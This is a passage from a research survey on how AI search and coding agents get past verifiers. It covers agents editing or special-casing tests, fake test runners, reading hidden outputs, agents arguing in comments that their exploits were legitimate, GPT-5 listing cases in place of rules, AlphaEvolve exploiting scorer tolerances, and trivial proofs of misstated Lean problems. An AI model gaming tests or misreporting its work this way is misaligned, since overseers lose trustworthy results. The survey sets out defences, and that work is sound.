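The exploit's share grows if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples (k) and a 5% chance of copying (θ), the factor is 0.31 on a task the agent solves 80% of the time (u), so the exploit dies out. On a task it solves 10% of the time, the factor is 2.5 and the exploit spreads. The experiments showed a similar pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the exploits over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents used exploits more and more, with increasingly persuasive comments arguing that they were legitimate.

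In another experiment, four agents, one of which exploited the tests, each wrote a solution. A fifth agent was told which solutions had passed and combined the four into one submission. The submission almost never contained an exploit when at least one honest agent had also passed, but it contained one much more often when only the exploiting agent had passed. The fifth agent could read the code, however, whereas an ordinary search that receives only a pass or fail cannot distinguish an honest solution from an exploit when both pass.

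Much of this evidence comes from models that learned to exploit tests during training. Hu and colleagues gave their source models documents about exploitable test software and then trained them against a leaky evaluator. Source models that went through only one of these steps spread almost no exploits. The Qwen figures also come from a model in training. ImpossibleBench and the benchmark audits study finished models, but reinforcement learning on coding tasks may already have shaped those models' behaviour. These studies show that exploits can appear during inference without further training, but not how often a model that had never had such reinforcement learning would produce them.

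### Protecting the tests

The simplest defence is to hide the tests from the coding system. In ImpossibleBench, this reduced successful cheating to near zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer check their work. Making the tests readable but not editable restored the lost performance. It reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but agents could still special-case the tests or return an object that compares equal to everything.

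Hidden tests also don't stop an agent from finding the answer elsewhere. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. When agents had internet access, a panel of language-model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for three models, mostly because the agents had looked up the original source code.

Search creates a further difficulty because it needs a verdict on every candidate. Each verdict gives some information about the hidden tests, so a search that uses enough verdicts can end up fitting those tests without access to them. People can check the final answer on a separate set of tests that the search never uses. But if they reject that answer and search again until one passes, the separate set has become part of the search.

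Another defence is to separate the candidate's code from the grading software. The authors of *Multi-step SWE* attacked their own verifiers before releasing their benchmark and found several ways through:

| Attack | Result | Defence added |
|---|---|---|
| A background process rewrote the file holding the reward | Passed | The score travels through a channel the candidate can't write to |
| A fake test runner reported every test as a pass | Passed | The grader's own test runner loads first |
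| A program read the expected outputs from disk | Passed 62 of 133 cases | The candidate's code runs under an account that can't open them |
| The submission secretly ran the official program instead of its own | Passed | The grader scans all files for the official code |
| A cache returned stored answers to repeated inputs | 194-fold speed-up, against 38-fold for the reference solution | Each timed call uses slightly different inputs |

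Isolation works well against tampering. Hu and colleagues ran each solution in a separate process without the usual test software and compared its output as text, which blocked all three exploits they studied. But some programs still passed this stricter check by hard-coding the answers to the test cases.

Generating or altering inputs at grading time addresses that problem. Both the cache in the table and a list of stored answers fail once the inputs change. The altered copies of public tests that Multi-step SWE uses, described earlier, work the same way. Someone still has to supply correct outputs for the new inputs, which is easy when the task is to speed up a slow but correct program and much harder when no correct program exists. New inputs also catch only the mistakes they trigger. A function that is wrong only for century years such as 1900 will pass tests on most random years, and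 it will also pass an altered test that changes 2023 to 2025.

Monitoring what the agent does can catch exploits that leave no trace in the final program. The Qwen Team penalised suspicious behaviour during training and added new patterns to its list as they appeared. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with flagged behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But both figures depend on the monitor, so an exploit it missed would count as a clean success. Zhong and colleagues could measure misses because every pass on their tasks was an exploit. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

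Attacking a verifier before using it, as the Multi-step SWE team did, finds gaps that nobody would think to list. Other groups have automated this by having one agent attack the verifier and another repair it. Luo and colleagues report that one such system reduced the rate of successful attacks on a benchmark of graphics-chip code from 62% to zero. Rajan cites another that reduced Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

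The result depends on the attacker, since stronger models find gaps that weaker ones miss. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits for 23 of them with one round of attacks. Repairs can also introduce errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct patch.

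Blocking a known exploit may also leave another route to the same information. After Luo and colleagues sealed the project history in one SWE-bench Pro task, the recorded exploit failed when replayed. But when agents tried the repaired task from the beginning, in one of seven attempts an agent found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment.

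## How are answer checks and numerical scorers fooled?

Answer checks and numerical scorers leave much less room for tampering than test suites do. The candidate is often just a number, a formula or a list of coordinates, which the verifier compares with a stored answer or uses to compute a score. A search can still return an unwanted result, because an answer check doesn't examine how the answer was reached and a numerical scorer usually relies on approximations.

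### Guessing against an answer key

Anyone who checks answers against a key already has the answers, so they usually run the search to get worked solutions for training a model, or to measure how many problems a model can solve. An answer that matches the key by luck is not useful for either purpose.

On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of N independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.75^N, which is 94% at N = 10. A search that doesn't repeat failed options needs at most four attempts. A larger answer space makes guessing less effective, but many guesses can still succeed. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the chance that at least one blind guess is right is only 1% with ten guesses but 23% with 256.

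Suppose a model can work out a four-option question one time in ten and guesses otherwise. Its answer matches the key 32.5% of the time, 10% through reasoning and 22.5% through luck. Ten attempts give a 98% chance of at least one accepted answer. But if only reasoned answers count as correct, precision is at most 31%, however long the search runs.

Checking only part of an answer makes guessing easier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training against faulty verifiers, uses a toy task in which a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The verifier checks only the last pair. Each digit in a pair is 1 or 2, so a blind guess passes one time in four, although there are 4,096 possible answers. Only one in 1,024 passing guesses is entirely correct.

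Guessing helps only when the search can check its guesses against the answer key, as in training, or when a grader allows retries. It also inflates *pass@N*, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts matches the key. On a question whose answer nobody knows, ten guesses among four options probably include the right one, but the search can't tell which it is, and a majority vote among blind guesses is right only a quarter of the time. Guessing is also harmless when a program can test an answer against the puzzle's conditions. For example, a filled-in Sudoku grid that satisfies the rules is a solution even if it came from luck.

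### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning in solutions that language models found by search. The solutions came from open models in the Llama and Qwen families, which generated up to 256 per problem on three sets of competition problems.

In one example, the answer was the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. In another, a model set out a plan for a problem about overlapping subsets, did none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245. A blind guess had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, so the model may have remembered the answer from its training data.

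Drawing more solutions generally raised accuracy, whether a program compared final answers or people also checked the reasoning. But the gap between the two measures persisted however many solutions were drawn, so more search didn't remove the flawed solutions. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of those with matching answers on harder problem sets. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model had a lower share of flawed solutions than the 70-billion-parameter general-purpose Llama model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

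Wang and colleagues also compared pass@N with best-of-N selection by a reward model. Pass@N was far higher when solutions were judged by their final answers, but the gap was much smaller once people had excluded flawed solutions. Part of the improvement that a better selector appeared to offer came from solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, which it should not choose anyway.

This evidence is limited because people could check only small samples (90 AIME problems and 100 from each of the other sets) and the models date from 2024, before long reasoning became common. The recheck by Rao and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar problem in newer data, where the share of flawed solutions rose with the number of attempts a model had needed. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-N searches, the reward model may have filtered out some of the worst solutions, which could explain why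 the gap persisted but did not clearly widen.

Accepting a correct number reached by bad reasoning does no harm if people need only the number, but it is a false acceptance if they want to train a model on the solutions or apply the method to another problem.

### When the comparison goes wrong

An answer check can fail to find the final answer in the model's response, or misjudge whether that answer is equivalent to the one in the key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in training, and concluded that programs that compare answers err mainly by rejecting correct ones.

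On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A checker may not treat "0.5" and "1/2" as the same number. Another audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.

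These false rejections can block a search entirely if the generator always writes its answers in the same unrecognised form. In one study in the review, such failures clustered strongly among eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this.

False acceptances are rarer, but one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand, meant to allow for rounding, would have this effect, and would also accept an answer off by ten when the correct one was 100,000. Off-by-one answers are a typical mistake in counting problems, so a search could easily propose one.

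The answer key can also be wrong. In one study, 16.4% of the model's answers marked wrong were actually correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. A faulty key is more certain to do harm in search than in training. In the training experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the outdated checker did little damage even though it gave the wrong decision in 10% of all possible cases. A search on one of those cases would not benefit from the checker being right about the others.

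Replacing the program with a language model doesn't solve the problem. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language-model judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Exact matching works well if the aim is only to avoid accepting wrong final answers.

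Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, but errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, training with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" drove the model's accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

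This conclusion doesn't carry over to search. Training averages over many answers, so an occasional random false acceptance doesn't consistently reinforce any one behavior. A search stops at the first acceptance, so a random false acceptance ends it just as a systematic one does. But random errors are easier to fix in a search, because repeating the check reduces them.

### Listing the cases instead of stating the rule

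Some answer checks test a general rule on examples, which makes special-casing possible again. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check tests only whether the rule labels every listed train correctly.

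Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, and the check accepted the list. GPT-5 sometimes disguised such a list as a rule by naming particular cars, so that a train counted as eastbound if it had any one of them.

The researchers detected these answers by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other properties. A real rule still works after the change, but a list refers to trains that no longer exist. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning against programmatic verifiers, produced lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, produced none. The models gave 458 lists on the ten hardest puzzle levels and 40 on the ten easiest.

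Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high increased the number of lists from 0 to 32 to 84. Each model gave only one answer per puzzle, so this measures the effect of longer reasoning, not wider sampling. It is still direct evidence that more inference compute can produce more exploits.

Helff and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI had trained its models, so they ran their own experiment with two identical models. The one rewarded by the usual check gradually learned to exploit it, while the one rewarded by the check with renamed objects did not.

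Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. If all the eastbound trains happen to have a short car as well as a red one, a rule about short cars passes both checks. Catching that mistake would require testing the rule on new trains. The study also covers only one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Numerical scorers are most useful when there is no answer key. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), by late May 2025 it had improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fallen short on the other eight.

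AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search of the kind described earlier. A language model modifies some of the better-scoring programs, and an evaluator runs and scores each new version. The evaluator is a deterministic program that the user normally supplies.

In the mode the team used most, each program searches for the object instead of constructing it directly. It has a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

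Evolving programs that search for solutions is efficient, but it exposes the scorer to far more attempts than there are model calls, so the search may find even a fault that only one in a million candidates would trigger. The evolved programs can also use numerical optimisation to raise the score directly, so they may reach a fault much sooner than random sampling would.

### Scores that were too good

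The team encountered an exploit on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself. For each function, the scorer had to find the smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1 and divide it by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411.

The scorer estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. When Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

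The team says that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The area under such a function is a simple sum. Its overlap with a shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so the smallest overlap must occur at a whole-step shift (as long as the steps divide the interval evenly). The scorer could then compute the ratio exactly from a finite number of sums. This restriction worked well on the related problems in the same group, where the team improved all the earlier bounds.

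Other loopholes appeared when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scorer tested it only at selected points. For example, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between those points. On a problem about polynomials, the team used a coarse set of points during the search to save time, then rechecked the results with a finer set, which has smaller gaps but can still miss violations between its points.

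Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, wrote in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in their verification code. He mentioned degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate solutions.

The two faults can combine. One of the 67 problems concerns equidistant points in convex polygons. Suppose a scorer for such a problem counts, for each corner, how many other corners lie at the same distance from it, and treats distances as equal if they differ by less than a millionth. If we replace each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 by four points, all within a ten-millionth of the original position, each of the twelve points appears to have eight others at the same distance, even though the polygon is still almost exactly a triangle.

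Requiring a minimum separation between the points would block this trick. Testing the distances for exact equality would remove the tolerance the trick depends on.

Some degenerate solutions are valid but useless. One problem asked for a counterexample to a mathematical inequality, and constant functions trivially make its two sides equal. The team penalized functions that were close to constant to steer the search away from them. The search didn't find a counterexample.

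A surprising score isn't always an exploit. On another problem, the team expected AlphaEvolve to confirm a region they had worked out by hand, but the search kept indicating a slightly larger one. The scorer was right, and the team had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved two inequalities the team had conjectured from the result.

### How a tolerance becomes a false record

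Most numerical scorers need some tolerance, because computers usually store numbers approximately. Two circles that touch exactly may appear to overlap by a tiny amount, and a scorer with no tolerance would reject a perfect packing.

The largest four equal circles that fit in a unit square have a radius of exactly 0.25, with one circle in each corner. If a scorer allows each circle to overlap its neighbour, or to stick out of the square, by up to 0.001, a search can place each centre 0.24975 from the two nearest sides and use a radius of 0.25075. Each circle then sticks out by 0.001 and neighbouring circles overlap by 0.001, so the scorer accepts a radius above the true maximum. A search that keeps the highest score will tend to use up the whole tolerance.

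The effect can be large enough to matter in real comparisons. In the 26-circle problem described earlier, the search's best valid result beat the human record by only about 0.002. A tolerance of 0.0001 would let every radius grow by 0.00005, which adds 0.0013 to their sum, about two thirds of that improvement.

Small tolerances can also add up. In one of the AlphaEvolve problems, the goal is to make a stack of blocks lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. The scoring code allows a small tolerance when it checks the balance of the blocks resting on each lower block, but it checks the stack as a whole strictly. A stack of 100 blocks that used the full tolerance at every level could exceed the true maximum by about 3.2 times the tolerance.

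AlphaEvolve didn't do this. It found the correct formula, and its program refers to the tolerance by name and stays two tolerances inside the limit. But the example shows that a generator can have access to the scorer's exact error tolerance.

### Stricter scoring

The best repair is often to make it impossible for a candidate to break the rule. In the example with four circles, the search could submit only the centres, and the scorer could calculate the largest radius that keeps the circles inside the square without overlap. For the centres in the false record, that radius is 0.24975, which is worse than the honest packing. Similarly, on a problem whose points had to lie inside a disc, the AlphaEvolve team's scorer moved any point outside the disc to its edge before calculating the score.

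Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors. Two circles don't overlap if the squared distance between their centres is at least the square of the sum of their radii. If all the coordinates and radii are fractions, a computer can test this using only whole numbers. The test can be slow, because the numbers in the fractions can become very long.

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and rounds outward at every step, so the true value always lies between them. A conservative scorer accepts a packing only if it is valid across the whole interval, and reports the worst score the interval allows. It may reject circles that touch exactly, but shrinking every circle by a billionth would usually fix that and barely lower the score.

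Shrinking doesn't work when the score is a whole number and the sizes are fixed. The *kissing number* problem, for example, asks how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve's scorer added up the overlaps, but rounding often kept the total from reaching zero. The team therefore searched for totals below about 10^-20. This tolerance was safe because they could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. They raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

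Georgiev and colleagues had not yet verified their *spherical designs* exactly. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as it has over the whole sphere. The scorer accepted a set if its error was below 10^-8, and some of the accepted sets were smaller than any in the literature. Georgiev and colleagues point out that these sets are only high-precision candidates, and that a computer-assisted proof could establish whether an exact design lies nearby. Without such a proof, these sets are weaker evidence than the kissing-number result.

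Strict checks are often too slow to run on every candidate. On one problem, the team compared a fast verifier that used approximate arithmetic, which they called leaky, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A search can use the fast verifier throughout and then recheck the winner with the slow one.

If the strict program runs only at the end, however, it can't recover valid solutions that the search has already discarded. It is safer to recheck the leading candidates during the search, as the reviewing agent did in the 26-circle problem.

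This kind of checking works well for a single finite object, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses deterministic verifiers in the same way to check proposed solutions to hard mathematical problems. But when a claim covers infinitely many cases, the scorer can test only a sample. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve wrote a program meant to work for any number of triangles, but the program did noticeably worse when that number was just above a power of two. An average score over many sizes could easily hide such a weakness.

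For another problem, the team wanted a construction that worked for infinitely many primes. They scored each program on many large primes, then asked a second AI system, Deep Think, to derive and prove a formula for the construction's size. In the three-dimensional case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that Lean could check. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did the five-dimensional one.

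## Does a checked proof establish what was meant?

A Lean check, like the one that confirmed AlphaProof's three-dimensional construction, is about as strict as a programmatic verifier gets. Even if the checker has no bugs (an assumption the next section drops), a search can still return something nobody wanted, because a person or a model must first translate the problem into a form the checker can read, and that translation can be wrong.

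In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, someone writes a *formal statement*, such as "for every year, this function returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100". The *kernel*, the small program inside Lean that checks proofs, then accepts or rejects a proposed proof of it. Acceptance means that the proof establishes the formal statement. Files often also include the problem in English, but only in a comment, which the kernel ignores.

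*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) claims that a model settled nine open conjectures and supports this with Lean proofs. But it warns that the kernel's acceptance of the proofs doesn't show that the Lean statements faithfully express those conjectures.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mismatches in five sets of Lean problems used to measure AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of these sets, which contain 10,318 statements in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and 398 came with proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the statement.

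Most of the findings are warnings, so they don't show that almost half of the statements are faulty. The checks flag a division whenever they can't prove that the divisor isn't zero, even if the file rules out zero in a way they don't detect. The researchers examined 55 warnings by hand, and 13 were false alarms. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and seven of the 13 versions are of the same benchmark, miniF2F.

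Half of the 398 certified findings flag facts that one benchmark, ProverBench, assumes without proof and that a prover could cite. FormalMath, the largest set, gives a clearer figure, with 141 certified findings in 5,560 statements, so the checks proved at most about 2.5% of its statements faulty. The true share is probably higher, because automatic checks can't detect when a statement leaves out half of the problem.

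Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Correcting another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the provers' scores because some of its statements had been weaker than the exercises they came from. These effects can cancel out, so a benchmark may have contained both kinds of fault even if correcting it leaves the average score unchanged.

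### How a statement goes wrong

Leaving out a condition can make a problem trivial. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A group is a set with a multiplication-like operation, and a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The usual proof shows that there is only one Sylow 13-subgroup, which must therefore be normal. The Lean version didn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can choose p = 1, which gives the subgroup containing only the identity element, and that subgroup is always normal. Requiring only that p be prime wouldn't fix this, since p = 5 gives the same one-element subgroup.

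A missing condition can also make a statement false. One competition problem is to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The Lean version left out the condition that the points are distinct, and if they all coincide there is only one midpoint.

A theorem whose conditions contradict each other can be proved whatever its conclusion. A problem shortlisted for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite string of letters that repeats every N letters and not at any smaller interval. The Lean version, since corrected, ruled out repetition at any whole-number interval below N, including 0. But every string matches itself after a shift of 0 letters, so no string meets the condition, and a model proved the theorem in a few lines without reasoning about strings.

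Translations also drop parts of problems. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality holds. Several Lean versions contain only the inequality, so a prover can get full credit without finding those cases.

Lean's conventions cause subtler faults. Every Lean function has to return a value, so Lean's library assigns values where ordinary mathematics has none. In the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 2 − 3 = 0 and 2/0 = 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because its theorems about division require a nonzero divisor wherever they need one. But people can forget the conventions when they write statements.

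For example, one problem asks on which of six days t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. If the Lean translation uses natural numbers, 4 − 24 evaluates to 0 and the total is 180, so the correct answer cannot be proved. Division by zero can instead make a false statement provable. In ordinary mathematics, only 1 and −1 equal their own reciprocals, but in Lean 0 does too, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

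### Why search favours faulty statements

Faulty statements matter more when a search runs over many hard problems, because a weakened statement may be the easiest one in the set. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection led by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports an audit of 100 of these statements, none of them open problems, that found 14 unfaithful. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The paper reports 14 as a minimum.

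Suppose 3% of 1,000 open problems are weakened in this way, and a search solves all 30 of them. If it also solves 3% of the other 970, it finds 29 genuine solutions, so about half of the accepted proofs are for the wrong problem. If it solves only 1% of the others, about three quarters are. The kernel can't tell the two groups apart, because every proof is valid.

A 3% success rate is plausible. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom considered significant and difficult. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the standard run, and four other models solved none.

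Those four failures are also mildly reassuring, because several models would probably have proved a badly weakened statement. The first attempts at a fixed set of 100 open problems from Formal Conjectures, made on a modest budget, also solved none. But when the collection's maintainers inspected the results of regular runs over the whole repository, they mainly found faulty statements, and they have corrected 291 so far.

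Wider search makes a prover more likely to reach a shortcut if one exists. Goedel-Prover tried up to 25,600 proofs for its hardest problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. AlphaProof Nexus, described in *OEIS Open* (2026), keeps a population of unfinished proofs and has language models revise them until one has no gaps. Either method can find a shortcut without aiming for one, because checking whether the assumptions contradict each other is an ordinary step in trying to prove something, and the search stops if they do.

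Many of these systems are allowed to disprove a statement instead of proving it, so the search can succeed either way. It could disprove the formal statement of the midpoint problem by putting all 997 points in the same place, which would not settle the problem that was meant.

### Open problems that turned out to be misstated

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, which Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

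In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, to prove problem 124 from its statement in Formal Conjectures. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) started, Bloom considered it a correct proof of a question Erdős had asked, but Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle proved the easier one, which appeared in two obscure problem collections in 1997. The proof doesn't seem to settle the harder version, from the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might simply have written the problem down wrongly in 1997.

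Accounts of the fault differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalisation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The Lean statement contained an unintended extra condition, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Bloom says the Lean version was a fair translation of what Erdős wrote in 1997. If so, comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

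In another case, the fault was entirely in the translation into Lean. A Sidon set is a set of numbers whose differences are all distinct. A perfect difference set modulo v is one whose differences produce every nonzero remainder exactly once, such as 0, 1 and 3 modulo 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set for some v. Alexeev and Mixon found that the Lean version accidentally allowed v = 0 (*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, 2025).

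Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary integer arithmetic, where we can extend any Sidon set by repeatedly adding a pair of very distant numbers that supplies a missing difference. The faulty conjecture was therefore probably provable, but Alexeev and Mixon showed that the intended one is false. A search could have returned a valid proof that seemed to confirm the false conjecture. Alexeev and Mixon had ChatGPT write their own Lean proof, which ran to thousands of lines, but they checked the statement carefully themselves.

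Sometimes nobody knows which statement of a problem is right. When AI systems solved problem 728 in January 2026, the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). A proof can then settle one reading of the problem, but people still have to decide whether that reading is the one that matters.

### Programs that meet a weak specification

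The same gap exists for verified software. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a *specification*, which states the conditions that the inputs must satisfy and the conditions that the output must then satisfy. The verifier accepts a program only if it can prove that the output conditions hold for every permitted input. This proof is a much stronger guarantee than passing tests, but it covers only the properties in the specification.

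If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, GenProg's trick of always returning an empty list still satisfies it, and the proof is very short. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, fixes this. Contradictory input conditions are even worse, because no input can satisfy them and the verifier then accepts every program.

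*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis by Max Tan, reports that training raised models' success rate with the Dafny verifier from 2.2% to 58.1%, but that the models were exploiting weak specifications with trivial programs instead of implementing the intended ones. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the training method both changed. Both come from training, not search, but a search that stops at the first verified program would accept the same trivial programs if the generator proposed them.

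### A verified compression library

Stronger specifications can still leave important parts of a program unprotected. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project that develops the language, describes how an AI converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct. A central theorem states that decompressing the compressor's output returns the original data.

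That theorem alone would not be enough, because a compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. Other proofs cover parts of the compression format, and the test suite would catch a program that only copies.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having an AI agent attack this library, called lean-zip. The agent didn't know the code had been verified, because kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation. It used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail, and ran more than 105 million of these tests in about 19 hours.

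The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it crashed the program with a 156-byte ZIP file. The file's header listed several exabytes of data, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the header. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the header with the actual size of the file.

The crash came from the module that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything, so it did not contradict any theorem. The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The attack failed against the verified parts, which is good evidence that proofs help where people apply them. But the description "proved the code correct" could easily lead a user to trust the archive reader as well.

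### Trying to prove the opposite

One easy check is to have a prover try to disprove the statement. The Formal Conjectures maintainers do this regularly and also run AlphaProof on new submissions. The table shows how this check applies to the faulty statements described above.

| Faulty statement | Provable as written? | Disprovable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| 997 points that may coincide | No | Yes |
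| t² − 12t + 180 in natural numbers | No | Yes |
| String that repeats after no smaller number of letters, not even 0 | Yes | No |
| Group of 312 elements, with any p | Yes | No |
| Inequality without the question of equality | Yes | No |

Disproof catches only the first two. Another automatic check, which tries to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone, would catch the string problem. The last two statements are true and consistent but weaker than they should be. An unexpectedly short proof may be the only warning, and an unreliable one, because some of the problems Erdős left really are easy. *Formal Conjectures* therefore requires people to inspect every result for an open problem.

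### Testing a statement on known cases

People can also check a statement against cases they understand. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures exist for this purpose or to establish basic facts about definitions. If a definition is wrong, a prover may be able to disprove a simple fact known to be true. The collection also states solved cases next to their open conjecture, so a disproof of a solved case would expose an error.

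For programs, the equivalent is to try the specification on wrong programs. Suppose an engineer specifies that a leap-year function must return true for years divisible by 400 and false for years not divisible by 4. A function that returns true for every year divisible by 4 meets this specification but is wrong about 1900. So the engineer adds that the function must return false for years divisible by 100 but not by 400. The first function now fails, but one that returns true only for multiples of 400 still passes, although it is wrong about 2024.

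A better check would be to prove that the specification allows exactly one answer for every year. That proof would fail for 2024, revealing the gap without anyone having to think of an incorrect program that meets the specification. But a specification can allow only one answer and still be wrong, for example if someone copied Excel's rule, which treats 1900 as a leap year. Many tasks also have several good answers. For example, two correct compressors can produce different files from the same data.

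Checking ordinary inputs by hand is still useful after a proof. Plant did this in *Breaking provably correct Leftpad* with several "provably correct" versions of Leftpad, a tiny program that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. The specification depends on what "length" means. Length can be counted in bytes, in the codes that represent characters, or in the characters a reader sees, and these counts can differ for accented letters and emoji. A proof about one kind of length therefore doesn't guarantee that padded text will line up on the screen.

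### Having people read the statement

A reviewer has to understand both the mathematics and Lean, and few people do. Formal Conjectures requires such a review for every contribution, and outside experts audited the initial set before its release in May 2025. The 14 unfaithful statements in 100 show that many errors can still pass review. Writing the statement can also take a lot of work. Tan cites a project in which a team of expert mathematicians took a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean.

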